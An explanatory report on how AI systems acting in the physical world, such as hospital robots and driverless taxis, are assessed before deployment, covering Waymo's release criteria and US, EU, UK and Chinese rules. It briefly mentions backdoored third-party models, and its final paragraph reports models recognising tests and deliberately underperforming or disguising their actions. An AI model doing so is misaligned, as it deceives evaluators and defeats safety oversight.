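# Assessing the safety, reliability and security of AI services before they operate in the physical world

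## What is assessed before an AI service enters the physical world

Pre-deployment assessment determines whether an AI system is safe, reliable and secure enough to start moving vehicles, machines or medicines among people. Such systems include driverless taxis, warehouse and hospital robots, surgical machines and controls in industrial plants. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) calls them "physical AI", meaning AI joined to a body that senses, decides and acts in the world. A slightly wider term, "AI-driven service", covers any service whose physical actions, or whose decisions with physical consequences, depend on a component trained on data, called the learned component. This includes a program that only advises a plant operator which valve to shut. In a robot, the learned component may be the software that detects people in camera images, while the wheels, the brakes and much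 of the remaining code are ordinary engineering.

In an example with invented figures, a hospital wants 20 robots to carry linen, meals and medicines along its corridors, each running 16 hours a day. It sets a target of no more than one injuring contact, in which a robot touches and hurts someone, per 100,000 robot-hours. Together the robots run 320 hours a day, so they reach 100,000 robot-hours in a little over ten months. The target therefore allows, on average, slightly more than one injuring contact a year across the fleet, or one in about 17 years for a single robot.

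### Harm, hazard and risk

Engineers use the words "harm", "risk" and "hazard" more narrowly than most people do. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) takes the usual definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety terms. Harm is injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances.

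Whether a hazard causes harm depends on the circumstances. If a robot brakes late in an empty corridor, the hazard stays latent because nobody is there to be hurt. If someone is standing in front of the robot, the hazard becomes a hazardous event, and harm follows if neither that person nor a back-up device deals with the event in time. In Nolte and colleagues' scheme, the probability of harm therefore depends on how often the source of the hazard appears, how long the system operates where it could hurt someone, and how often someone or something can still control the event.

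Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot's detection of people fails briefly once every 500 hours, that somebody is in its path in one of 20 such failures, and that nine people out of ten step aside while the tenth is hurt. The rate is then 1/500 × 1/20 × 1/10, or one injury per 100,000 robot-hours, which is exactly the hospital's target. If the same robots, with the same software, worked in a ward for frail patients where only half the people could step aside, the rate would rise fivefold, to one injury per 20,000 robot-hours. If the whole fleet worked there, it would injure nearly six people a year.

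Even this calculation is probably too optimistic, because it treats the three factors as independent. Adelard, a London safety consultancy, warns in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), that AI is more likely to behave unexpectedly on inputs that its training data represent poorly. A patient in a gown and on crutches may be both harder for the software to recognise and slower to get out of the way.

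Residual risk is the risk that remains after the hospital has fitted bumpers, limited the speed and trained its staff. Nobody can bring it to zero in a place as open as a street or a corridor, because developers cannot foresee every situation. Nolte and colleagues argue that rules that assume zero risk is achievable would leave developers in legal doubt or, at worst, keep the technology out altogether. The vehicle industry therefore defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) reports that the UN rules of June 2026 also require manufacturers to demonstrate that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the draft rules by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a threshold below which any residual risk must fall.

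The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. UN Regulation 157, an older rule for vehicles that still have a driver, uses a competent and careful driver as its comparison. This is arguably a harder test, since ordinary traffic includes tired and drunk drivers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the European rule in March 2026 but did not change its definition of unreasonable risk. A hospital has no such ready-made comparison. It could use porters pushing trolleys if somebody has counted how often a trolley runs into a patient, but otherwise it has to choose a threshold and justify it.

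### Safety, reliability and security

Safety is about avoiding harm. Reliability is how consistently a system does its job over a stated time and under stated conditions, and security is how well it resists deliberate interference. The hospital's robot can do well on any two of these and still fail on the third.

A meal-delivery robot that stops every few metres because its software mistakes shadows for people is safe but unreliable. It injures nobody, but the meals arrive cold. Designers can always gain some safety in this way, but Nolte and colleagues note that doing so makes vehicles less mobile. Adelard argues that if a system's outputs are limited to values that are harmless in every combination, a random number generator could produce them safely, so harmlessness alone cannot justify using AI. British nuclear operators must also show that they have reduced risk as low as reasonably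 practicable, which requires showing that the AI is preferable to a conventional alternative.

However, stopping is safe only where a stationary robot does no harm. A robot that stops and blocks the doors of a resuscitation room can injure a patient without touching them, and a safety target that counts only injuries from contact would not include this one.

Suppose instead that the robot delivers every meal on time but takes the blind corner by the lifts at full speed on every trip. This robot is reliable but unsafe. It may have no fault in the engineering sense, because every part works as its designers intended. The European rule for vehicles separates "functional safety", which covers hazards caused by a malfunction, from "operational safety", which covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as those from a missed detection, fog or foreseeable misuse. Exponent would add a third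 group of risks specific to AI, including biased data and variable model behaviour. All 20 robots run the same software, so they all take the corner in the same way. Adelard cautions that spreading a task over many identical AI systems brings limited benefit if one systematic fault can make them all fail.

In the last case, the robot works well for months until an outsider gets into its control system and drives it into a stairwell. The robot is insecure from the start, but months of safe and reliable operation don't reveal this because nobody attacks it during that time. Nolte and colleagues list malicious attack as a separate source of hazard, alongside electronic failures and functional shortcomings. Developers also often build on a model that another company has trained, and Adelard points out that such a model can already contain a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only under particular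 conditions.

Measures that improve safety, reliability or security can weaken one of the other two. For example, a large stop button on a hospital robot protects patients, but it also lets any visitor halt the medicine round.

### Who tests, who judges and who answers for the result

Testing, assessment, certification and accreditation are easy to confuse. Testing means running the system and recording what happens, as when engineers push a dummy into a robot's path 200 times and measure where the robot stops. Assessment means judging whether all the evidence, including test results, is good enough for the intended use. In certification, a body states in writing that a product or a company's process meets named requirements. In accreditation, a national body (in Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service) recognises that a certifier is competent and impartial for a defined kind of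 work. A robot may therefore have a valid certificate for its emergency stop, from an accredited certifier, before anyone has assessed whether it should run in a particular hospital.

The parties involved know different things about the system. The developer builds it and trains the learned component. The deployer uses it at a site. The assessor, who may work inside or outside the developer's company, judges the evidence, and the regulator sets and enforces the legal requirements. One organisation can hold two of these roles, as when a taxi company develops its own driving software. In the hospital, the developer and deployer are separate, which creates a practical difficulty because the robot's maker may never have seen the corner by the lifts and the hospital may not get access to the training data.

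Legal responsibility falls on different parties under different rules. In ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a summary of discussions with nuclear operators about two possible uses of AI, the regulator allows an operator to hand some governance work to suppliers but still holds the operator legally accountable. In European law on automated valet parking, where a car parks itself, the European Commission instead makes the manufacturer solely responsible for meeting the technical requirements, whoever else helps run the service. A hospital that buys robots needs to know which arrangement applies before it relies on its supplier's paperwork.

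### Why learned components are hard to assess

Older methods for checking safety-critical software begin with a complete specification. Engineers describe what the software must do on every input, trace each requirement through the design to code and a test, and remove the faults they find along the way. According to Adelard, this first step is not possible for learned components. Nobody can write a rule that determines whether any given camera image contains a person. If someone could, conventional software would work and would probably be the better choice. The written requirement is therefore no more detailed than "detect people", and the training data supply the rest, serving in practice as the specification. If a robot's developer collected few pictures of people in wheelchairs, the specification has a gap that no requirements document will show.

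The most common kind of test does not reveal what is missing from the data. Developers usually set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest, and measure its performance on the part they set aside. Good results are evidence that the model fits the data. But if the data contains no examples of wheelchairs, the model can score very well without ever being tested on one.

Testers of ordinary software cannot try every input, so they concentrate on boundaries. For a speed limiter set at 5 km/h, they might try 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 and infer the rest, because they can read the code and know that nothing odd happens at other speeds. This shortcut does not hold for learned components, whose output is often a much less orderly function of their input. Small changes in the input can alter the output, and Adelard reports defects far from the edge cases where a tester would think to look. A robot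 that stops for a person at three metres and at two could, in a certain light, fail to stop at two and a half. Some models attach a confidence score to each output, but Adelard finds little evidence that the scores match the probability of being right and advises against relying on them in operation.

When engineers repair conventional software, they can usually show which parts the repair affects and retest those. Retraining a model can change its behaviour on all inputs, including those it handled correctly before, and even the order of the training data can affect the result considerably. A new version that recognises wheelchairs may have become worse at recognising children. Adelard therefore expects that any change to what goes into training will require revalidating the whole model. ONR holds that not every change requires complete revalidation, so long as the operator has a proportionate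 way of judging the impact. The two positions partly address different things, since ONR is considering planned maintenance and upgrades of every kind, and a change such as new tyres surely does not require full revalidation. For a retrained model, though, it is hard to see how anyone could judge the impact without running most of the tests again.

Adelard concludes that, for anything beyond the simplest applications, an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. It bases this on how such components are developed and on the nuclear industry's demanding standards, not on a count of failures in service. Adelard does not rule out using AI, but it shifts the burden of proof from the component to the whole system around it. An operator can argue that the system tolerates the AI's failures, that other parts prevent those failures from causing harm, or that the AI removes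 more serious risks than it introduces.

The hospital could try all three. A light, padded robot moving at walking pace may touch people without hurting them. A mechanical switch in the bumper can cut the motor regardless of what the learned component does. The robots may also spare porters back injuries from moving heavy trolleys. Adelard would still put a robot that plans its own movements in its most difficult class, full autonomy, and expects such systems to be acceptable only where every possible behaviour can be shown to be safe, for instance in an enclosed space. A hospital corridor is not enclosed, so the argument would have to rely heavily on the limits on weight, speed and force.

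ONR is somewhat more hopeful than its consultants. It reports signs that suitable design of the surrounding system may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications, and it found no fundamental reason the two uses it discussed would conflict with existing regulation. Both uses involved software that analyses and sorts images, and ONR says its summary is not a formal regulatory position. The findings are encouraging for an inspection tool, but they are weak evidence that a machine moving among patients could be shown to be safe.

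### What the hospital has to settle

An assessor first needs a specific claim from the developer and the hospital, because "Is the robot safe?" is too vague to answer. They might claim, for example, that one version of the software, on one model of robot, will cause no more than one injuring contact per 100,000 robot-hours. They must also define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work, which might include the main corridors by day and exclude the ward for frail patients. Evidence comes next, and the developer may present it in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for that use. Finally, someone with the authority to refuse must accept the remaining risk, which at the target rate is slightly more than one injured person a year.

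## Company documents: who assesses a release and who approves it

At Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, an internal Safety Board decides whether the remaining risk of a new version of its system is acceptable. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by nine Waymo employees, explains how the company reaches that decision. It sets out twelve acceptance criteria, used in a readiness review to judge the evidence about one version, and describes the groups that apply them. In *Safe to Deploy*, a summary for general readers, Waymo describes this as more detail than any other driverless-car company had made public. Waymo's website still directs readers to the paper for the criteria.

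### What a review covers

A review starts when Waymo wants to change something that affects safety, such as the driving software, the area of operation or the model of car. The review covers a "configuration", meaning the software and hardware in a particular vehicle for a particular use, such as carrying paying passengers. Waymo also states the cities, the size of the deployment and the operational design domain, so approval for a small fleet in a dry city doesn't apply to a large fleet in a snowy one.

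The example below is a version that takes the cars onto freeways. Waymo announced in *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) that it was opening freeways to a growing number of riders around San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Favarò and colleagues describe the approval process in general and give no results for any single release, so the freeway details below are invented.

Before such a version carries passengers, Waymo can only predict how safe it will be. Its staff base the prediction on tests of the new version and road data from earlier versions that behave similarly enough to be relevant. Years of driving on city streets would show much about how the cars behave around cyclists but very little about how they merge into fast traffic. Favarò and colleagues accept that confidence in a prediction depends on the kind of data behind it, and they treat the road record after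 release as a separate check on the prediction.

### Six criteria that measure driving

Six of the twelve criteria measure how the car drives. For the most familiar, Predicted Collision Risk, Waymo estimates how many collisions per million miles the new version will have at each level of severity, and compares this with a rate for human drivers, adjusted for a fair comparison. Serious collisions are too rare for analysts to rely on real ones alone, so they also use near misses and simulate how events could have ended otherwise, for example if a test driver had not taken the wheel. They also check whether the new version is worse than the last one, and look separately at particular kinds of encounter.

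For Collision Avoidance Testing, engineers present the software with conflicts that other road users start and compare its response with a reference, such as a model of a sober driver who is watching the road. The High Severity Assessment focuses on situations that could seriously injure someone. Analysts list the situations they can reasonably foresee, measure how the car performs in them, and track how often new ones turn up. If dangerous situations missing from the list keep turning up, it is probably far from complete, however well the car performs in the listed ones.

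Another criterion covers vulnerable road users: pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. Analysts gather the notable events involving these people from all the other criteria and judge them together. Without this step, a new version that handles cyclists slightly worse could still get a better overall score because it handles cars much better.

Under Rules of the Road Compliance, Waymo staff translate traffic law into testable requirements. The car must reach a minimum score in set groups of scenarios, and Waymo also sets target rates, such as violations per mile, for the most important rules. Someone then reads a sample of the events, because a rate does not distinguish a car that edges over a line from one that runs a red light.

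Impeded Progress covers cars that stop where they shouldn't, drive too slowly or get stranded. A stalled car is mostly a nuisance on a quiet street, but it may cause a crash beside a freeway. Waymo therefore sets target rates for stops near fast routes, for delays to other traffic and for cars that staff have to retrieve, and estimates how much such events add to collisions. A hospital could apply the same idea to a robot that blocks the doors of a resuscitation room.

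### Six criteria that check work

The remaining criteria mainly concern whether people have finished a piece of safety work and done it properly. Favarò and colleagues give System Safety, Verification and Validation, Risk Management and Field Safety as examples. Cybersecurity and Conservative Severity Estimates seem to belong with them, because Waymo satisfies both largely by working through known vulnerabilities or bugs.

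In System Safety, analysts first work out what could cause each hazard, from a broken part to foreseeable misuse, then estimate its probability and the worst harm it could plausibly do. If the risk from a cause exceeds the target, engineers must reduce it. The reviewers look at how much of this analysis is complete and how thorough it is.

For Verification and Validation, specialists write requirements and attach a measurable test to each. Suppose a freeway version must detect a stopped lorry at a certain distance but fails to in heavy rain. Staff assess the risk from this failure, which does not automatically end the release. If they rate the risk above "very low", it goes to the Risk Management process. If engineers cannot reduce the risk to that level, it becomes an "Escalated Issue" with a deadline. Waymo requires a review and an approval for each Escalated Issue.

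Conservative Severity Estimates deals with bugs found on the road or in simulation. Staff trace each bug to its root cause and assume the worst plausible outcome, even if the actual event was harmless. The work is complete when every bug in scope has received an appropriate decision, which is presumably not always a repair. Field Safety concerns cars already in service. Staff watch for new sources of harm and consider whether to suspend all or part of the operation.

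A company can complete all this work and still have an unsafe car, because fixing every known bug does not remove the unknown ones. Yet Waymo could hardly do without such criteria, because all six of its driving measures concern the car's behaviour on the road. The twelve criteria contain only checks on work for the hardware and for operations such as maintenance and remote assistance (in which staff advise the car in ambiguous situations). A part that fails once in a hundred million miles will probably never fail during a test, so engineers have to reason about it in advance.

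The driving criteria include some that are partly qualitative, such as the assessment of encounters with cyclists and pedestrians, and the other criteria include precise figures about a process, such as the number of overdue Escalated Issues.

### Who reports, who recommends and who decides

Waymo assigns each evaluation method to an owner, an expert who runs it and maintains its technical standard. Before an evaluation begins, the owners propose targets for the coming release. The Safety Framework Steering Committee, a group of senior technical and managerial leaders, reviews these proposals and turns them into guidance. The Safety Board then approves the guidance, with or without changes.

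Once the results are available, the same people repeat the sequence. Each owner writes a report on the release and presents it to the others. The committee weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Board decides. Approval can come with conditions on where, how much and how soon the new version drives. Senior leaders can also question the technical experts directly, which matters because a worrying result could otherwise seem less serious after passing through two levels of management.

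The order matters because a target chosen after the results are in can be fitted to them. Suppose Waymo predicts that its freeway version will have 2.2 collisions of a given type per million miles. If the Board has already approved a limit of 2.0, anyone who wants to proceed must explain why exceeding it is tolerable. If no limit exists, people who want the release launched, and may have spent a year working on it, can sincerely argue that 2.5 was always a sensible figure.

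Targets fixed in advance can still be too easy. According to Favarò and colleagues, they rest on the expertise of those involved in the assessment, and the person who proposes a target also runs the method that will measure performance against it. The committee and the Board are there to catch targets that are too easy. Waymo can revise or reconfirm targets when its methods or the scope of a release change, so an outside reader would also want to know how often it has changed them and whether they became stricter or looser.

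### Why one missed target does not decide the result

No criterion automatically outranks the others at Waymo, and Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom amounts to unreasonable risk. They reason partly that the criteria measure different things. Nobody has a reliable way to add up the risks of a hacked car, a failed brake and a misjudged left turn, so the Board uses judgement to combine the results.

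A statistical argument also supports leaving room for judgement, though Waymo does not make it. Suppose a version is good enough in every respect, but chance variation in the data gives it a 5% probability of missing the target on each of the twelve criteria. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A rule that any miss blocks the release would then reject nearly half of all adequate versions, and managers would soon be tempted to set easier targets.

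The opposite risk is that good results in eleven areas will outweigh a bad result in the twelfth. An earlier Waymo paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), warns that overall rates can hide how a car performs in a single situation, and recommends judging individual events as well as averages. A freeway version might mishandle lane closures and still have an excellent collision rate because it rarely meets them. Somewhat reassuringly, the 2025 paper reports that single events have blocked an entire deployment and have led Waymo to restrict one that was already running.

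It is harder to establish how much discretion the Board has. According to the 2023 paper, a missed target delays approval and sets off engineering work. The 2025 paper places more emphasis on the overall picture. The two accounts are consistent if a missed target interrupts the process without deciding its outcome, but neither paper reports how often the Board has approved a version that missed a target. According to the 2025 paper, some criteria may also carry more weight than others. New criteria, for instance, often begin as background information and join the formal review only after a trial period. The weights are not public.

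The Board also has information from outside the twelve criteria. Other reviews examine whether the company's operations and incident teams can support what the new version does. For freeways, that support might include reaching a stranded car in fast traffic. A new sensor or a new model of car can prompt a further review. Staff also compile a "hillclimbing report" of frequently measured indicators, which shows whether a software change has moved performance in the intended direction.

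### Keeping the safety case apart from the methods

Waymo has its safety case written by people who are not responsible for the methods. The safety case is meant to show that releases in general, not just one, will be acceptably safe if staff consistently apply the company's methods, criteria and governance rules. The twelve criteria form the main branches of the argument. For each, the writers have to argue that the criterion is reasonable and show that the method produces credible evidence that a version meets it.

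The owner of a method knows it best but also has the most reason to believe in it. Somebody else is more likely than the builder of a simulator to ask whether its simulated drivers brake as real ones do. Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the separation helps to expose "epistemic defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim that come from gaps in what the company knows. The format of the safety case has the same purpose. Next to each argument and its evidence, the writers must fill in one column with its limitations and another with the alternatives and why the company rejected them. These extra columns respond to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that people who build safety cases tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think.

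Certified safety experts lead the writing team. Other Waymo specialists, including the owners of the methods, check that the text describes each method and its limits correctly, and another internal reviewer then looks for bias. This is better than letting the owners write about their own work, but everyone involved works for Waymo, and the owners help revise a document that is supposed to test their methods. The 2023 paper defends the arrangement as a balance between accuracy, efficiency and expertise. An outside team would have less at stake in the result, but it would need a long time to learn how the methods work and would probably depend on the owners to explain them.

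### What Waymo withholds

The 2025 paper contains no numerical targets. In the High Severity Assessment, the letter X appears in place of a percentage. Favarò and colleagues explain that industry and regulators will have to agree on what to measure, and then on minimum benchmarks. This is a good reason for not proposing a common standard yet, but a weaker one for withholding the figures Waymo itself uses, since the company must already have chosen them to run its reviews.

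Other Waymo publications describe how the company sets some of its benchmarks, including the model of an attentive driver and the human collision rates. An outsider can therefore find out what Waymo compares its cars with, but not how well the cars have to do. Two companies could publish the same twelve criteria even if one required its cars to match the average human driver and the other required a tenth of the human collision rate.

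Without these numbers, an outsider also cannot check whether the company relaxed a target between two releases or whether a version fell short of one. That would require both the thresholds and the results. The 2023 paper is explicitly about methods and does not include the safety case itself, whose entries link to internal evidence. It also does not explain how the Safety Board chooses its members or settles a disagreement. According to the paper, engineering, product, operations, safety and legal staff take part across the three levels, so people with a commercial interest in a launch may well be among those who judge it.

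### What TÜV SÜD audited

An outside auditor can see documents that are not public. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited the programme behind its safety case. The auditors reviewed the company's policies, including those for creating claims, identifying evidence and managing the whole process. They also interviewed employees to check whether staff applied the policies consistently.

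TÜV SÜD assessed the programme against the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) guide to assessing safety cases and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for structured arguments of this kind. The AVSC is an industry group. Waymo says the programme followed all the guidance in the guide and met the requirements of the standard. A separate audit of remote assistance included a site visit of several days. TÜV SÜD had previously evaluated Waymo's programme for police, fire and ambulance crews.

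The interviews make this audit somewhat more than a check of paperwork, since they provide evidence that employees know and use the policies. But the audit covered how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. Waymo's announcement mentions no tests of the cars, no verdict on a particular release and no judgement on whether the targets are strict enough. An auditor could confirm that Waymo has a sound procedure for approving targets without assessing the targets themselves. Bijoy Bhaskaran, a director at TÜV SÜD, speaks of procedural rigour and evidence of implementation, which fits the work described. Waymo's statement that the audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence" goes well beyond that work.

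### How other companies divide the work

Waymo develops its driving software and runs the taxi service, so it has no separate customer to satisfy before a release. Hitachi, the Japanese industrial group, sells mostly to businesses and governments. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to an international questionnaire, the AI-based systems it supplies go through a quality check and then acceptance tests with the customer. Hitachi calls the quality checker a "third-party organization" but explains only that it is independent from the development process, so it could be an outside laboratory or Hitachi's own quality department.

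Hitachi classifies a project as high-risk if it affects human life or fundamental rights, or if it influences people's emotions and thoughts. A specialised committee assesses the ethics of these projects. General risk assessment begins as early as when Hitachi estimates the work. Quality staff use a checklist to examine the development process and the training data. An AI governance office under the Chief Legal Officer sets the rules for these assessments, and governance teams in each department assess individual cases with the people on site.

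This arrangement is closer than Waymo's to the situation of a hospital buying robots. Acceptance tests would let the hospital send a robot round the blind corner by the lifts before paying for it. Hitachi also promises to give customers who ask appropriate information about the data used to tune their systems. It doesn't define what counts as appropriate, so a buyer would do well to settle that in the contract.

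In a sponsored article, Hitachi says that researchers in its research arm first assess their own projects, and an AI Ethics Committee with members from each research centre then examines the results. This review takes place at the planning stage and again before the group shows its work to outsiders. For low-risk projects, generative AI helps with the checks and drafts comments, but people make the final decision. The research covers robots that sense their surroundings and work out safe limits for their own movements. Approving a demonstration of such a robot is a much smaller step than approving its use among patients, which the article does not describe as part of the committee's role.

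Favarò and colleagues at Waymo point to two developers of driverless trucks, Aurora and Gatik. Aurora has published the structure and topics of its safety case, and Gatik has published a framework that includes a commitment to validate its judgement of safety. Outsiders can see from Aurora's list if a topic such as maintenance or remote assistance is missing, and they can hold Gatik to its commitment. Neither the list nor the commitment identifies the person who can refuse a release. In their paper, Favarò and colleagues say that all earlier publications left open how a developer gets from a general framework to an actual decision, though they have an interest in presenting their own paper as the first to explain this.

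The table compares the reviewers in the procedures described by Favarò and colleagues, Waymo and Hitachi. "Not stated" means the company's account does not include the information.

| Reviewer | Qualification | Independence | Power to stop a release | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's methodology owners | Technical expertise in their own method | Low: they run the method that they report on | None of their own; they report results and propose targets | A report on each release |
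| Waymo's steering committee | Senior technical and managerial leaders | Internal, above the owners | Can recommend against approval | Target guidance and a draft recommendation |
| Waymo's Safety Board | Not stated | Internal, with final accountability | Yes | Not stated in detail; its decision covers targets, approval and conditions |
| Authors of Waymo's safety case | Led by certified safety experts | Internal, separate from the owners | Not stated | The safety case, with limitations and rejected alternatives |
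| TÜV SÜD | Testing and certification company | External | Not stated | Audit findings, which Waymo summarised publicly |
| Hitachi's quality checkers | Not stated | Independent from development | Not stated | A checklist on the process and training data |
| Hitachi's customers | Vary with the customer | External to Hitachi | Presumably, by refusing to accept the system | Not stated |

The column on stopping a release contains only one unqualified "yes". Hitachi probably has managers who can halt a project, but a hospital could not identify them from what the company has published. The hospital would have to ask Hitachi for a name, and could also ask when that person last refused a release and what happened next.

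Company documents are weakest as evidence on questions of practice like these. The 2023 Waymo paper acknowledges a related limit: the quality of an argument does not show whether the driving system is good or bad. The same holds for a well-designed approval procedure. To judge whether Waymo follows its own procedure, an outsider would need records of refused releases, missed targets and changed thresholds. The nearest public substitute is the interviews that TÜV SÜD conducted. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, the second halt to its freeway service that year. Nobody could tell from the published procedure whether the reviewers had overlooked the cars' trouble with construction zones, had known of it and accepted the risk, or had not followed the procedure.

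## Laws, standards and accreditation: what must be checked and by whom

Waymo's Safety Board is part of Waymo. Whether an outsider must also judge a product before release depends on the country and the kind of product. A law can let the manufacturer declare that its product complies, require an outside body to check it first, or leave the decision to a public authority. A company that sells in several markets may face all three.

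### The manufacturer declares: cars in the United States

An American carmaker can sell a new model without federal approval once it certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, can test cars afterwards, investigate defects and oversee recalls. States can also require their own permits, which is how California could bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

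The federal brake standard requires a control that a person works by hand or foot, so a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals can fail the standard even if its brakes are excellent. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping this requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. According to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026), these vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance as other cars, though under different test procedures.

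The proposal covers whether the taxi can stop when its software commands it to, but neither the proposal nor any current federal standard covers whether the software gives the command in time. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully certify a car whose learned component fails to recognise a school bus.

NHTSA wants to fill this gap by identifying "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them, according to an interview with the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, reported in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Officials will first ask the public and the industry for comments, and they hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

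Morrison wants manufacturers to be able to know "with certainty" whether their vehicles comply. This is the strongest point in favour of self-certification. The company that knows the car best is responsible for it and doesn't have to wait for an official's opinion. The weakness is that faults may be discovered only on public roads. NHTSA's plans follow incidents in which Waymo cars drove through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles, but certification could not have caught the problem because it included no rule about construction zones.

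Objective tests would help, but any list of them will only sample the situations a car may meet. Adelard observes that nobody can write a complete specification for a learned component, and this applies to regulators as well as engineers. Developers can also train their software on a test that is public and fixed, so a car might stop for the school bus every time on the test track but miss one parked at an odd angle.

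### An outside body checks: robots in the European Union

Suppose a German company makes the hospital's delivery robots and wants to sell them across the EU. The main law it must follow is the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer checks its own design, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. But a short list of products needs an outside check, including safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and similar systems built into a machine.

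In one version of the robot, a learned component decides from camera images whether someone is in the way, and nothing else triggers the brakes. If the component counts as self-evolving, the company must take the system to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for such checks. The notified body may examine the design and a specimen, or assess the company's whole quality system.

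In another version, the learned component only plans routes, while a laser scanner with conventional software triggers the brakes. The company can then usually approve the robot itself. This gives designers a legal reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function, which is close to what Adelard would advise. The law is also open to dispute. A model that stops learning before sale does not evolve once it is in the hospital, so a manufacturer might contend that the outside check doesn't apply to it.

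The EU AI Act of 2024 builds on these product laws. As adopted, it treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under a law such as the Machinery Regulation. The company must also manage the AI's risks, control the quality of its training data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The notified body examines this work as part of the same assessment. These provisions mostly do not apply to driverless cars, because the EU approves vehicles under separate laws. Other EU legislation covers the cybersecurity of digital products.

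The 2024 text applied these duties to AI in products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, largely because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. Machine makers also objected to complying with two overlapping laws. A robot company planning a launch should therefore check what has changed since the 2024 text.

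An outside examiner is useful because it has seen other companies' robots and mistakes, and has no launch date to meet. However, the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and can take its next product to a more lenient one. An independent examiner also still needs a standard to apply. If nobody has agreed how many images of wheelchair users a training set should contain, two competent bodies could reach opposite conclusions about the same robot.

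### A public authority authorises: driverless taxis in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides whether a vehicle may drive without a human. A driverless taxi first needs the ordinary approval for its construction. Its developer then applies to the Secretary of State for Transport to have it authorised as a self-driving vehicle. The taxi must be able to drive safely and legally, with nobody monitoring it, in the places and circumstances that the authorisation covers. Ministers must also publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

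Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. This company must be of good repute and have the money and competence to meet its obligations. If nobody in the vehicle can take over, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys. The government can attach conditions to the authorisation, suspend it or withdraw it. A company that conceals or falsifies safety information can be prosecuted.

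This model is attractive because the person who makes the decision is accountable to the public and has nothing to gain from the launch. If things go wrong, regulators already know which company to pursue. American law and the EU's machinery rules also hold manufacturers responsible, but neither requires a minister to decide in advance that a particular machine drives well enough.

The main objection is that the state may lack the capacity to do this work. Officials have to judge evidence that specialists find difficult, and many of the people who could help them work for the companies applying. The process is also slow. The Act became law in May 2024, but the government planned to have the full system in place only in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that small commercial pilots could begin earlier, in spring 2026.

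### China's framework grades the risk

The choice between these models partly depends on how much harm a product could do. In September 2026 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a new scheme for grading that risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the committee China's most influential AI standards body.

The framework is guidance, not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

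TC260 grades risk by where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, and matches protective measures to the grade. A program that suggests cleaning times in one hospital would presumably rank low on all three, while robots that choose their own routes among patients in 500 hospitals would rank much higher. The 2025 version of its framework used the same three dimensions and sorted risks into five levels, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

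Including scale is sensible because identical software repeats the same mistake in every robot. A fault that would injure one person a decade in a small fleet could injure hundreds in a large one. European machinery law nevertheless imposes much the same requirements on a company that sells ten robots as on one that sells ten thousand.

Version 3.0 also has a separate list of risks for "embodied AI". *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for systems that can learn from, reason about and act in the physical world. TC260's list starts with perception, which can fail when something blocks a sensor, the light suddenly changes or an attacker feeds in false signals. It then covers physical action, where a mistaken decision by the model, a control error or a broken part can injure someone. The third area is close contact between people and machines, including cases in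 which a machine crosses bodily boundaries or nobody knows who is responsible for an accident. The last is groups of machines, where one robot's failure can spread to the rest.

TC260's framework also warns that models can distort their own assessments, citing industry reports that some models recognised they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or disguised what they had done to get a more favourable result. An outside laboratory that runs the same tests as the developer might not notice.

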